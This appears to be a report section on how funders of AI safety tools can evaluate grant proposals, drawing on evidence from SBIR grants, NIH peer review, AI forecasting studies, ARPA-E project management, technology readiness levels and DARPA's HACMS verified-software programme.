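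Part of the explanation is who applied. Of the companies that won the first grant, 37 percent did not apply for the larger one. Of these, 19 percent raised venture capital within two years of their first award, compared with 8 percent of those that applied and won. Howell suggests in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, that the rules deterred stronger companies, since an applicant could not change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors. A safety funder could make the same mistake by tying a second payment to the original research plan instead of to a result.

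After allowing for the effect of the grant itself, Howell found that the officials' rankings of companies were "entirely uninformative about outcomes". The strongest predictor of a high rank was the number of small-business grants a company had already won from other agencies, even though the $150,000 grant did less for companies with many earlier awards. But the officials ranked only companies they considered fundable, so they may have been good at turning away hopeless ones. Commercial promise was also only one of their three criteria.

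### Why the first grant worked

Howell considered three ways in which $150,000 could lead to later investment, and the most likely is that the company builds a prototype and shows investors that the technology works. A seal of approval would be of little use to investors if the officials' rankings predict nothing, and nearly all of the roughly 30 investors Howell interviewed thought the grants did not serve this purpose. If the extra cash alone explained the effect, $1 million should have done more than $150,000. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that wants to generate electricity from ocean waves, won its first grant in May 2011 to test its generator and mooring lines. It raised $1.6 million that November, and its chief executive said the testing had helped.

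This is an argument by elimination. The department did not monitor how companies spent the money, and Howell could not rule out that some investors took the award as a good sign. But Santoleri et al. later tested the effect of such a signal directly, in a European programme that gave some companies a quality label and no money. Those companies did not improve, while grants had sizeable effects. Such grants do not work everywhere, though. An Italian study, presented alongside Howell's result in the slides *The causal effects of R&D grants*, found no effect.

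For safety tools, the best-supported lesson is that a small grant for a first test can change what happens to a project next. But the test may reveal less about a safety tool than about a wave generator, whose failure to produce power is obvious. A backdoor detector can find every backdoor its developers planted and still miss those planted by others. To get the benefit Howell found, a safety funder has to specify what the first grant will test, preferably on cases from outside the team. Later investment, like Theorem's high valuation, reflects expected profit rather than safety.

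How a funder words its call can matter too. Howell and three colleagues compared two kinds of competition in the US Air Force's version of the programme. In conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In open ones, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition raised a company's chances of having its technology adopted by the military and of getting venture capital, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either. This was partly because the open competitions drew in companies that had rarely worked for the military, but they also had larger effects among companies that entered both kinds. Safety funders who publish lists of the tools they want therefore have some reason to run an open track as well.

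### Review scores in health research

Energy officials may just have been poor judges. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, relies on panels of scientists who discuss and score each proposal. The NIH converts the scores into percentiles, with 0 as the best.

Li and Agha (2015) examined 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared proposals that the same panel judged in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, had 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer patents. The reviewers apparently noticed something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

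Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They excluded grants with percentile scores worse than 20, because the NIH now seldom funds such proposals, which left 102,740 grants. Within this group, scores explained only about 1 percent of the variation in output. They also calculated the ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random one from the less-cited half. It was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Only grants in the best two percentiles drew significantly more citations than the rest, and 17 percent of grants with a perfect score produced no citations.

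The two results are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, so a 15 percent drop is about 43, while the standard deviation was 574. A difference of 43 citations is clear in the average of many thousands of grants, but it is almost no help in predicting which of two particular proposals will do better. Li and Agha address whether panels add any information, but a funder with two good proposals and money for one is in the situation that Fang and colleagues describe.

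### Why good proposals are hard to rank

A panel that can tell weak proposals from strong ones may still fail to rank the strong ones. Suppose the quality of all proposals has a standard deviation of 10 points, and reviewers' errors have the same spread. Differences in quality then account for half of the variance in scores. Now suppose a first round removes the weak proposals, and the standard deviation of quality among the rest is only 4 points. If a new panel's errors are as large as before, quality accounts for only 16/(16 + 100), or about 14 percent, of the variance in its scores, because the remaining proposals are more alike.

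The other difficulty is that nobody knows some of the facts that determine whether a project succeeds. Any competent reviewer would reject a plan for a backdoor detector that includes no way to test the detector. But if two plans both have a capable team and a sensible test, which one is better may depend on facts about neural networks that haven't been discovered yet.

Neither NIH analysis shows directly that panels are good at spotting weak proposals. Both cover only funded grants, because a rejected project leaves no results to count. Fang and colleagues say it is generally agreed that reviewers can identify serious flaws, which is plausible, but general agreement is a different kind of evidence from grant results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also casts some doubt on the findings for the top two percentiles, raising the possibility that famous scientists get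 both better scores and more citations because they are famous.

Reviewers' errors are large. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a trial of ways to make reviewers more consistent, cites earlier work on nine US National Science Foundation programmes, in which agreement between reviewers ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Nobody seems to have found a simple way to make reviewers agree more. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement was associated with factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Several factors were, but most of the effects were small.

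*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Applications with better average scores earned more citations, but reviewer disagreement did not predict citations. This is evidence against the view, held by some funders who favour risky bets, that disagreement is a good sign because a brilliant idea will divide a panel. The sample is small and includes only applications that won funding, so the study can't rule out that a few divisive ideas do extremely well. Still, a split panel is not a reason to fund a safety tool unless someone can explain what the enthusiastic reviewers saw in it.

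An applicant's record may be more useful than reviewers' scores. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* summarises an analysis of 13,303 applications in which reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with how much the applicants went on to publish. The best predictor was the applicants' earlier publications and citations. This fits the impression from the Long-Term Future Fund review that people who had already done similar work did better. But the finding is partly circular, because people who publish a lot tend to go on publishing. A long list of papers is also weak evidence of whether someone can build a safety tool.

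In a 2026 competition held by grantmaking.ai, 33 of 581 applications won. If the NIH pattern applied there, which is only a guess, reviewers could have identified the best 12 or so, but their ranking of the next hundred would have been close to random. Most of the winners would have come from that hundred. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could identify the best 20 percent of proposals and then draw lots among them. A safety funder with many similar proposals could instead give small grants to more of them and decide whether to continue funding each project once it has results.

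### Carrying out the ideas that reviewers scored

Citations are a loose measure of whether medical research succeeded, and they take years to arrive. AI experiments can be scored within months, which allows a more direct test of reviewers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran such a test at Stanford University, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They started with research ideas from human researchers and an AI system that experts had already scored. They randomly assigned 43 of these ideas, 19 human and 24 AI, to researchers who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

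The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone ran an experiment, reviewers preferred the AI ideas to the human ones on every criterion. Afterwards, the AI ideas' scores for effectiveness and overall quality fell by nearly two points, to below those of the human ideas, although with 43 projects this final difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the comparison between humans and AI is out of date. The accuracy of the reviewers' predictions is more relevant to a funder.

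Reviewers predicted the later scores badly. For the human ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the AI ideas it was −0.09. The correlation for the AI ideas' excitement scores was −0.32, so the ideas that excited reviewers most at first tended, if anything, to be rated less exciting later. These samples are very small. With 19 ideas, a correlation of 0.16 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.57, so reviewers could still be moderately good at predicting the later scores. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell is much stronger.

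The reviewers' comments help to explain the drop in scores. When they had only an idea to judge, they often took for granted that it would work. "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", one wrote. Once there were results, reviewers complained that a method was hardly better than a simple prompt, that it was expensive to run, or that the researchers had compared it only with the weakest alternatives. Some of the plans had also been unrealistic. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Reviewers had been impressed by another's plan to have native speakers judge the output, but the researcher used an AI judge instead to save time and money. Si and colleagues found six changes of this kind, but when they excluded those six, scores for the AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ones.

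All 43 ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, and six were about safety, including defences against users who try to get round a model's restrictions. These ideas are closer to safety tools than solar panels or medicine are, but still far from a verification toolkit that takes years to build. Reviewers of safety tools seem likely to assume success as these reviewers did. A proposal for an interpretability method usually describes what people could do if it worked, and a reader excited by that can easily forget to ask how likely the method is to work.

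Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, so carrying out an idea cost roughly $2,700 in fees, plus computing. The researchers could also keep the project and publish it, which made the work more attractive than the pay alone would have. Even if a similar trial cost ten times as much, a funder considering a $500,000 grant could spend about 5 percent of that amount to test whether the method works, which reviewers would otherwise have to assume.

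### Experts and language models as forecasters

Reviewers who score a single idea may disagree about what counts as exciting. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower task with a definite answer. A forecaster reads descriptions of two methods with the same purpose, such as two ways of getting a model to break its rules, and predicts which did better on most of a set of tests. Wen and colleagues took the pairs from conference papers, trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 older pairs, and let it search for earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

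For comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts and gave each group of five some pairs on a topic they knew, 45 pairs in all. One of the topics was alignment. The experts' majority vote was right for 48.9 percent of the pairs, no better than a coin toss, while the trained model was right for 64.4 percent. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after seeing the answers, raised the experts' accuracy to 60 percent, but a funder can't know in advance who that expert will be.

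On average, the experts sided with their own group's majority 75 percent of the time, about as often as reviewers agree on conference decisions. That is only slightly above the 69 percent expected if five people voted by coin toss, since each person's own vote helps form the majority. Three of five referees liking a proposal is therefore very weak evidence that those three saw the same merit in it.

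The experts' 48.9 percent and the model's 64.4 percent differ by only seven pairs, and the confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 35 to 63 percent for the experts and 50 to 77 percent for the model. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each prediction. A grantmaker who talks to the applicants and calls referees should have more information, although the study doesn't show how much this would help.

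On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the trained model was right 77 percent of the time. Other leading models at the time, including OpenAI's o3, did about as well as guessing without the special training. Wen and colleagues also tested whether their model relied on superficial clues. In one test, they added the name of a famous laboratory to the losing ideas, and the model's accuracy held up. In another, they looked at pairs in which the more mathematical method had lost. The human experts often wrongly chose that method, but the model did not. Safety funders, who receive many proposals full of advanced mathematics, could take this as a warning not to be swayed by it, though the result rests on a small part of an already small sample.

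In the hardest test, the model had to predict whether each of 33 unpublished ideas from the Stanford experiment would beat its baseline. It was right in 21 cases, or 63.6 percent, with a confidence interval from about 47 to 78 percent. That interval includes 50 percent, so the model may be no better than chance. A funder would also want to know how often it would have been right by always betting on the baseline. Proposals for new tools resemble these unpublished ideas more than they resemble the methods in conference papers, so 64 percent is a better guide than 77 percent to how accurately such a model could judge them.

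*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the task to 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards and trains much smaller models, to shortlist ideas before anyone pays to test them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of ideas that language models produce with the range in published papers. It doesn't compare the ideas' results, so it can't show which kind works better. It also cites evidence that AI-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and give too little weight to novelty.

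A forecasting model might help a safety funder with 500 applications decide which to read first. Using it to reject applications would be harder to defend, because it predicts only which of two methods will score higher on existing tests, and both may be useless against a deceptive AI system. If funders relied on it, applicants could also run the same model on their drafts and reword them until the prediction was favorable.

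### What a funder's own forecasts show

Funders can check a probability forecast against what happens, but they can't check a reviewer's score of 7 out of 10 this way because it doesn't predict a specific outcome. Open Philanthropy's staff attach probability forecasts to the grants they recommend. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, gives an example in which the investigator is 70 percent confident that a project will reach its first milestone within a year.

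Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as they predict, so that, for example, about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance come true. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy had recorded 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 were ready for checking and staff had scored 743. Staff were well calibrated overall but overconfident when they gave chances of 90 percent or more. A reader of the results suggested that grantmakers might sound more certain because they want colleagues to approve a grant.

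To choose between projects, a funder needs forecasts that separate likely successes from likely failures, a property statisticians call resolution. Forecasts can be well calibrated without it. Suppose that 60 percent of a funder's grants reach their first milestone. A forecaster who gives every grant a 60 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the funder choose between them. A second forecaster gives half of the grants a 90 percent chance and the other half a 30 percent chance, and 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second reach the milestone. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and the funder can use the forecasts to pick the grants more likely to succeed.

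The Brier score measures both calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In the example, the forecaster who always says 60 percent scores 0.24, and the one who separates the grants scores 0.15. Open Philanthropy considered its own Brier score reasonably good, but attributed this mostly to calibration and saw more room for improvement in resolution. Its staff had a fair idea of how often projects succeed in general but a poorer idea of which ones would. Fang and colleagues found the same weakness at the NIH.

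These figures probably overstate the staff's accuracy somewhat. Staff chose what to forecast and usually scored their own forecasts. Many overdue forecasts were unscored because staff were waiting for the grant to come up for renewal. If failed projects seldom apply for renewal, their forecasts may go unscored the longest, and the 743 scored forecasts would include too many successes. Open Philanthropy found no clear relationship between a forecast's accuracy and its time horizon, but that may only be because staff avoid distant questions they can't answer. About half of the forecasts covered two years or less.

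GiveWell, which recommends charities and grants mainly in global health, checked its own forecasts and found them slightly too optimistic. It could not score some of them on time because projects had taken longer than planned and the necessary analysis did not exist yet. Safety funders can expect the same problem with new tools, so forecasters should state whether a late result counts as a failure.

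Funders can easily use the same method. Before paying, a grantmaker might write down a 40 percent chance that a detector will beat its baseline on unseen backdoors within a year, and ask a colleague to score the forecast later. One forecast proves little, because a 40 percent chance is compatible with either result. After 50 forecasts, the funder could check whether outcomes it gave a 40 percent chance happen about 40 percent of the time, and whether the grants it was most confident about did better than the others.

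### Ending projects early

If nobody can rank good proposals reliably, a funder can rely less on its first choice and keep the power to change its mind. ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's agency for high-risk technology, works this way. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) reports that most public programmes interfere little once they have made a grant, but ARPA-E's staff can abandon a project, or cut or extend its budget or timeline. The paper calls these powers real options, a term from finance for the right to decide later, when more is known.

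ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy research, reviews each project's milestones and work plan every quarter, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. An assessment by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that agency staff changed milestones, budgets and timelines when necessary. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that a project's manager can end it quickly if it makes no progress.

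This evidence shows that a public funder can work in this way, but not how much better its projects do as a result. Measuring that would require comparing them with similar projects that were not managed so closely. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) also mention that their analysis in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, a later paper on how the agency uses its staff's judgement, began as consulting work for the National Academies' assessment, so the two sources are not independent.

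Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits research with a definite mission in an early-stage technology that may still improve greatly. Many safety tools fit that description. They are also easier to check every few months than most energy hardware, because a funder can test a detector on new models without waiting for anyone to build a factory.

The main obstacle to reviewing every project each quarter is staff time. AI safety funders have something like $20 million to give away this year for each grantmaker, which is too much for anyone to review that often. A funder could manage only its largest grants closely and set a single decision date for each smaller one. It also has to allow for misleading early results. A detector may do badly in its first three months because of a software fault, and a funder who ends projects at the first bad result will end some that would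 have worked.

Personal commitment also makes projects harder to stop. Under the ARPA model, the same person designs a programme, chooses its projects and manages them, so the person who decides whether to stop a project is the one who argued for starting it. A stopping rule helps if the funder and the team write it down before the work begins.

The freedom to revise milestones makes this harder, because a manager who likes a project can rescue it by moving the target. Some revisions are harmless: if a team discovers that its test set contains mislabelled models, replacing the set makes the result more informative. But if a team promises to catch 80 percent of backdoors, catches 55 percent and then asks for a target of 50, the new milestone would make a failure look like a success. The funder may still have good reasons to keep paying, perhaps because no other method catches more than 30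 percent, but it should record the original target as missed and treat the request for more money like a new application.

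## Technology readiness levels and DARPA's test of verified drone software

A team finds it harder to change a target that comes from a scale somebody else wrote. The best-known scale for new technology is NASA's technology readiness levels, or TRLs. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised a seven-step version in 1974, which NASA formally defined in 1989 and extended to nine steps in the 1990s. Industry and other government bodies now use TRLs with their own small changes.

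### What each level requires

| Stage | Level | What someone has demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 | The basic principle, observed and reported |
| Idea | 2 | A possible use for it, worked out on paper |
| Laboratory | 3 | The critical function, in an analysis or experiment |
| Laboratory | 4 | Components that work together in a laboratory |
| Realistic setting | 5 | Components that work in conditions like those of real use |
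| Realistic setting | 6 | A prototype system that works in such conditions |
| Realistic setting | 7 | A prototype system that works in the real environment, which for NASA is usually space |
| Proven use | 8 | The finished system, which has passed its tests |
| Proven use | 9 | The finished system, which has done its job on real missions |

A new kind of spacecraft battery, for example, reaches level 3 when a chemist shows that a single cell holds its charge, and level 5 when a set of cells works in a chamber that simulates the cold and vacuum of space. It reaches level 7 when a prototype works in orbit, and level 9 only when it has powered a real mission.

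The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) that the levels are ordered by the environment in which someone has tested the technology. The definitions do not cover how good the battery is, so a mediocre battery that has flown for years is at level 9, seven levels above a brilliant design that no one has started to build.

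A funder can check a technology readiness level because it is a claim about something that has already happened. If a team rates its backdoor detector at level 4, the funder can ask to see the laboratory test. The level doesn't show whether the detector would lower any risk, or whether someone else would have paid for it.

### A version for machine learning

Machine learning software that works on its developers' data can still fail on its users' data. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) adapts NASA's scale with this problem in mind. It adds a level 0 for theory and a review at the end of every level.

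| Level | Evidence needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Sound mathematics, a hypothesis and a research plan |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data |
| 2. Proof of principle | Reproducible results in a simulated setting that support the earlier claims |
| 3. System development | Well-designed, tested code that others can build on |
| 4. Proof of concept | Useful results on real data from a practical application |
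| 5. Capability | Completion of all the checks that the team set itself at level 2 |
| 6. Application development | Product-quality code, tests on altered and adversarial data, legal compliance |
| 7. Integration | Tests of critical scenarios inside the larger system |
| 8. Flight-ready | A demonstration that the final version meets every requirement |
| 9. Deployment | Continuous monitoring and regular further reviews |

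The reviewers change as the technology matures. The head of the research group decides alone at level 0, and fellow researchers decide at level 1. Engineers join at level 3, product managers usually see the work for the first time at level 4, and the panel at level 8 represents everyone with a stake in the product. Lavin and colleagues want level 5 to be difficult to pass because the organisation then commits to building a product.

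Technologies can also move down the scale. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or lower, and a team can return to basic research when a review shows it needs to. A system has the level of its least mature part, so a polished interface does not raise the level of an untested detector.

One of the worked examples began at level 0 with pure mathematics, a curved geometry for arranging unlabelled data into a hierarchy. At level 2 the researchers tried it on synthetic images, and it looked promising for picking out unusual ones. Between levels 3 and 5 they settled on two uses, finding defects in metal surfaces and helping pathologists find cancer in slides of brain tissue. Reviewers at this stage added requirements that a research team might have left until much later, such as showing users how confident the model was. They also worried that pathologists might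 mostly give the system slides they found difficult, which would skew the data it learned from.

The brain tissue tool was at level 4 on its summary card, although it classified the five main types of brain cancer with more than 97 percent accuracy. According to the card, this result assumed that images in use would come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and a new source of images would require retraining the whole model. Nobody had validated the tool for other diseases. A funder who saw only the accuracy figure might have thought the work was nearly finished.

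Makers of safety tools could easily fill in a card like this. It is less clear whether the whole system of levels and reviews leads to better products. Lavin and colleagues call their approach "proven", but they support it only with examples, including this one from Lavin's own research. They don't compare projects that used the levels with similar projects that did not.

### Whether immature technology leads to overruns

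For *Best Practices*, a 1999 report, GAO auditors rated the readiness of 23 new technologies from military and commercial projects and compared the ratings with how the products turned out. They concluded that programmes were better placed to succeed if they had shown that their technologies were highly mature before starting product development. Immature technologies had been a main source of problems in weapon systems, which often cost more and took longer than planned.

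The US Army's Future Combat Systems, a programme for new weapons and information systems, is an extreme case of relying on immature technology. GAO found in 2008 that 42 of the programme's 44 critical technologies were still immature halfway through its schedule, and the programme was later cancelled, according to Nextgov's *GAO Guide Helps Agencies Tell When Emerging Tech is Primetime Ready* (2016).

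This evidence is limited because twenty-three technologies is a small sample and a cancelled programme is an easy example to find in hindsight. Ambitious programmes also tend to need new technology and to run late for other reasons, such as complexity, so immaturity may not explain the whole difference. The mechanism is still plausible, because when engineers design a vehicle around a sensor that does not work yet, everyone whose part connects to the sensor has to wait or start again.

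GAO advises programmes not to start developing a product that depends on a technology until the technology reaches at least level 6, and preferably level 7. Before then, they can choose a more mature alternative, rely on the technology for less or keep developing it. In AI safety, the nearest equivalent to such a product is a release procedure that a company designs around a detector. If the detector is below level 6, the company could, for example, use it to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to clear any for release. Funders can make a first grant before level 6, since its purpose is to raise the technology's level.

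GAO wants assessments to be credible, objective, reliable and useful, and sets out five steps: plan the assessment and choose a team, identify the critical technologies, assess them, write a report, and use it in decisions. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way and the system can't meet its requirements without it. If a tool combines a familiar dashboard with an untested interpretability method, assessors should therefore spend their time on the method and look for evidence such as test reports. GAO encourages developers to assess their own technology for their own purposes, but distinguishes these self-assessments from the formal, independent ones that inform major decisions. In reviews of many programmes, GAO traced delays and rising costs to overly optimistic assumptions about how a technology would mature.

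### What a level leaves out

A technology's readiness level does not show how hard the next level will be to reach. GAO says that a readiness assessment does not measure a project's risk or its ability to meet its budget and schedule. Two backdoor detectors could both be at level 4 but have very different prospects, if one needs only more computing power to work on large models and the other depends on an unconfirmed theory of how large models store backdoors.

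A readiness level also doesn't show whether a technology will work with others. Two components that are both at level 9 can still fail when connected, so some organisations have added separate scales for integration and for whole systems. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), which adapts the scale to autonomous systems, lists others for manufacturing, commercialisation, data and human users. Sheshadri and colleagues ran into this kind of integration problem when they gave auditing tools to an AI agent.

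KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, a guide from a British innovation network, says the scale works best in complex engineering projects that combine several partly developed technologies. The scale may be less useful to a research team with one piece of software, which has less need for a common language for comparing parts.

Assigning a level takes judgement too. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, from the electronics industry group iNEMI, describes the levels as a "subjective, but expert, view" of a technology's maturity. The phrase most open to dispute is "relevant environment", which separates level 5 from level 4. Applicants have a reason to choose an easy environment, so the funder should define it before the test.

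### HACMS: from a quadcopter to a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested software under demanding conditions in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. It wanted vehicle control software that hackers could not take over. It paid one set of teams to build the software and another, the red team, to attack it.

The builders used formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software obeys a written specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) says that two earlier achievements were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. One was CompCert, a verified compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. The other was seL4, a verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what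 every other program can reach. Both already worked, but nobody had shown that such components could protect a whole vehicle from skilled attackers.

The programme paired open vehicles, which every researcher could study, with restricted ones closer to military use. The open aircraft was a small quadcopter, and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Researchers tried their methods on the quadcopter before Boeing's engineers applied them to the helicopter.

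Before any of this, the red team spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The builders report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) that the red team compromised the helicopter within an hour. These results gave DARPA a baseline. The work then ran in three 18-month phases, and at the end of each the builders had to hand over working vehicles for another attack.

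The levels in this table are rough estimates from NASA's definitions and not DARPA's own ratings.

| Stage | What the builders tested | What the attackers had | Rough level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before HACMS | Verified components on their own | No attack on a vehicle | 4 |
| Phase 1 | Quadcopter | Full knowledge of the design and code, but no physical access | 6 |
| Phase 2 | Quadcopter and helicopter | The same, plus full control of the camera software on board | 6–7 |
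| Phase 3 | Helicopter in flight with a safety pilot | Malicious software already on board | 7 |

In Phase 1, the builders wrote about 80,000 lines of new code for the quadcopter. The new version had only about 80 percent of the original's ability to follow a planned route. They proved that the software was memory safe, which rules out a large family of common programming errors, and that it would discard any malformed or unauthenticated command. They also proved that any valid command the quadcopter received would eventually reach the motor controller, but this did not cover commands blocked by radio jamming. After six weeks, the red team had not broken in.

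Engineers can rarely rewrite all the software in a real system, so in Phase 2 the builders added ordinary, unverified camera software. They used seL4 to isolate it from the flight-critical software, and DARPA gave the red team full administrator control of the camera's compartment. The red team could wreck the camera software, but it could not escape the compartment or disturb the flight. The helicopter's flight tests came 18 months earlier than planned, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

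In February 2017 the helicopter flew its course near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious software attacked it from within. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers.

### What the proofs covered

The builders could not prove everything about the helicopter's software in a programme lasting less than five years. The microkernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof runs to some 480,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues report that writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took 11 more, not counting the nine spent on better proof tools. At that rate, a full proof for the helicopter's roughly 127,000 lines would take about 140 person-years. This estimate is crude, since other verified systems needed less effort for their size. AI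 systems that write proofs should reduce the labour.

The builders concentrated on isolating programs from one another. The proofs about seL4 show that one component cannot interfere with another except through channels the designers allow. Much of the new code inside these components was written in a language that prevents certain errors but does not guarantee that a program does what its author intended. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial, unverified operating system, and a second computer running seL4 protected it. In their article, seL4's developers report that the tools did not yet prove that the whole system was secure.

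A proof also depends on its assumptions. When other researchers tested compilers with random programs, they found errors in CompCert too, but only in a part the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. In six years of computing time, they found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code. These results give funders reason to value what a proof covers and to ask what it leaves out.

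The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack". It also says that vulnerabilities remained. Some came from specifications that did not match what people wanted. An aircraft could leave its intended area, and a ground vehicle could hit obstacles because its software had a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Other vulnerabilities concerned communications, much of which DARPA had placed outside the programme's scope early on. The red team also warned that non-experts could misuse the verified tools and overestimate the guarantees they had.

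People who worked on the software described it more generously. Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, which led the air team, said at a briefing that the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). In a paper a year later, Cofer and colleagues wrote more carefully that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the parts of the aircraft that his team had re-engineered. The later statement is compatible with the red team's report, but the earlier one is too broad, which shows that developers can overstate their results even when their work is excellent.

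DARPA compared the HACMS vehicles before and after the work, but did not pay another team the same amount to secure the same vehicles by conventional means. Any careful rewrite might therefore have produced some of the improvement. The red team did compare the final vehicles with others it knew, and judged the HACMS vehicles resilient "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". The red team had little reason to flatter the builders, but this was its informed opinion rather than a measurement.

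The same red team had been telling the builders about weaknesses since the start, so the final attack was not a holdout test either. In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker convention DEF CON, where new attackers also failed, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers. The convention lasted only days, so they had much less time than the red team.

### Eight years to the next step

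During Phase 3, HACMS researchers studied how their tools could help other military systems, including small ground robots and satellites. Each study produced a report, and some included a trial on part of the system. *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)* (Andronick, 2019) reports that organisations around the world were using seL4 in a growing number of applications. DARPA also applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, according to its *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025).

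Wider adoption has been slow. In June 2025, eight years after HACMS ended, the US Air Force became the first service to choose an aircraft for a new DARPA pilot programme, which pays for adding such tools to weapon systems already in use. It picked the MQ-9 Reaper drone, partly because the technical and cultural barriers were lower there, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). Each pilot project lasts about two years and should show how much money, time and expertise the tools require. seL4's developers had written in their article that their approach could cost less than traditional testing, but military buyers evidently don't yet know what it would cost them.

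DARPA is also offering seed money for smaller, 18-month projects. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* explains that a red team will assess each system before and after the developers apply their tools, much as in HACMS, but this time the projects will also record the effort involved.

Several things held the tools back. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. They add that society has traditionally not held software makers responsible for flaws in their code, which weakens the financial case for proofs. DARPA says the tools are also less polished than conventional ones and take longer to learn. A readiness level would not have reflected any of these obstacles. By the rough estimates above, HACMS went from level 4 to level 7 in less than five years, but the first pilot on an aircraft in service did not begin until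 eight years after that.

A funder of safety tools could therefore pay for a trial with a potential user well before the research ends. The HACMS studies in Phase 3 were a step toward this, but a report on how a tool might help is much weaker evidence that it is useful than a user's decision to keep using it.

### Applying the levels to AI safety tools

Public examples of funders using readiness levels to judge AI safety tools are hard to find. *RAIL* (2026) presents an automatic classifier for the readiness of AI technology, and cites earlier attempts to estimate levels from publication records or with language models. Such methods could help a funder sort a large field of tools, but they cannot replace a test, since there may be many papers about a tool that nobody has tried on a model its makers did not choose.

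The table shows one way to translate NASA's levels.

| Level | What a safety tool has to show |
|---|---|
| 3–4 | It works on the makers' own models and test cases |
| 5 | It beats the baseline on unseen cases that somebody else prepared |
| 6 | The complete tool still does so on newer models and against people who know how it works and try to defeat it |
| 7 | A developer's or auditor's own staff get useful results with it on their own models |
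| 8 | The finished version meets error rates that the user set in advance |
| 9 | It keeps meeting them in regular use, including on new models |

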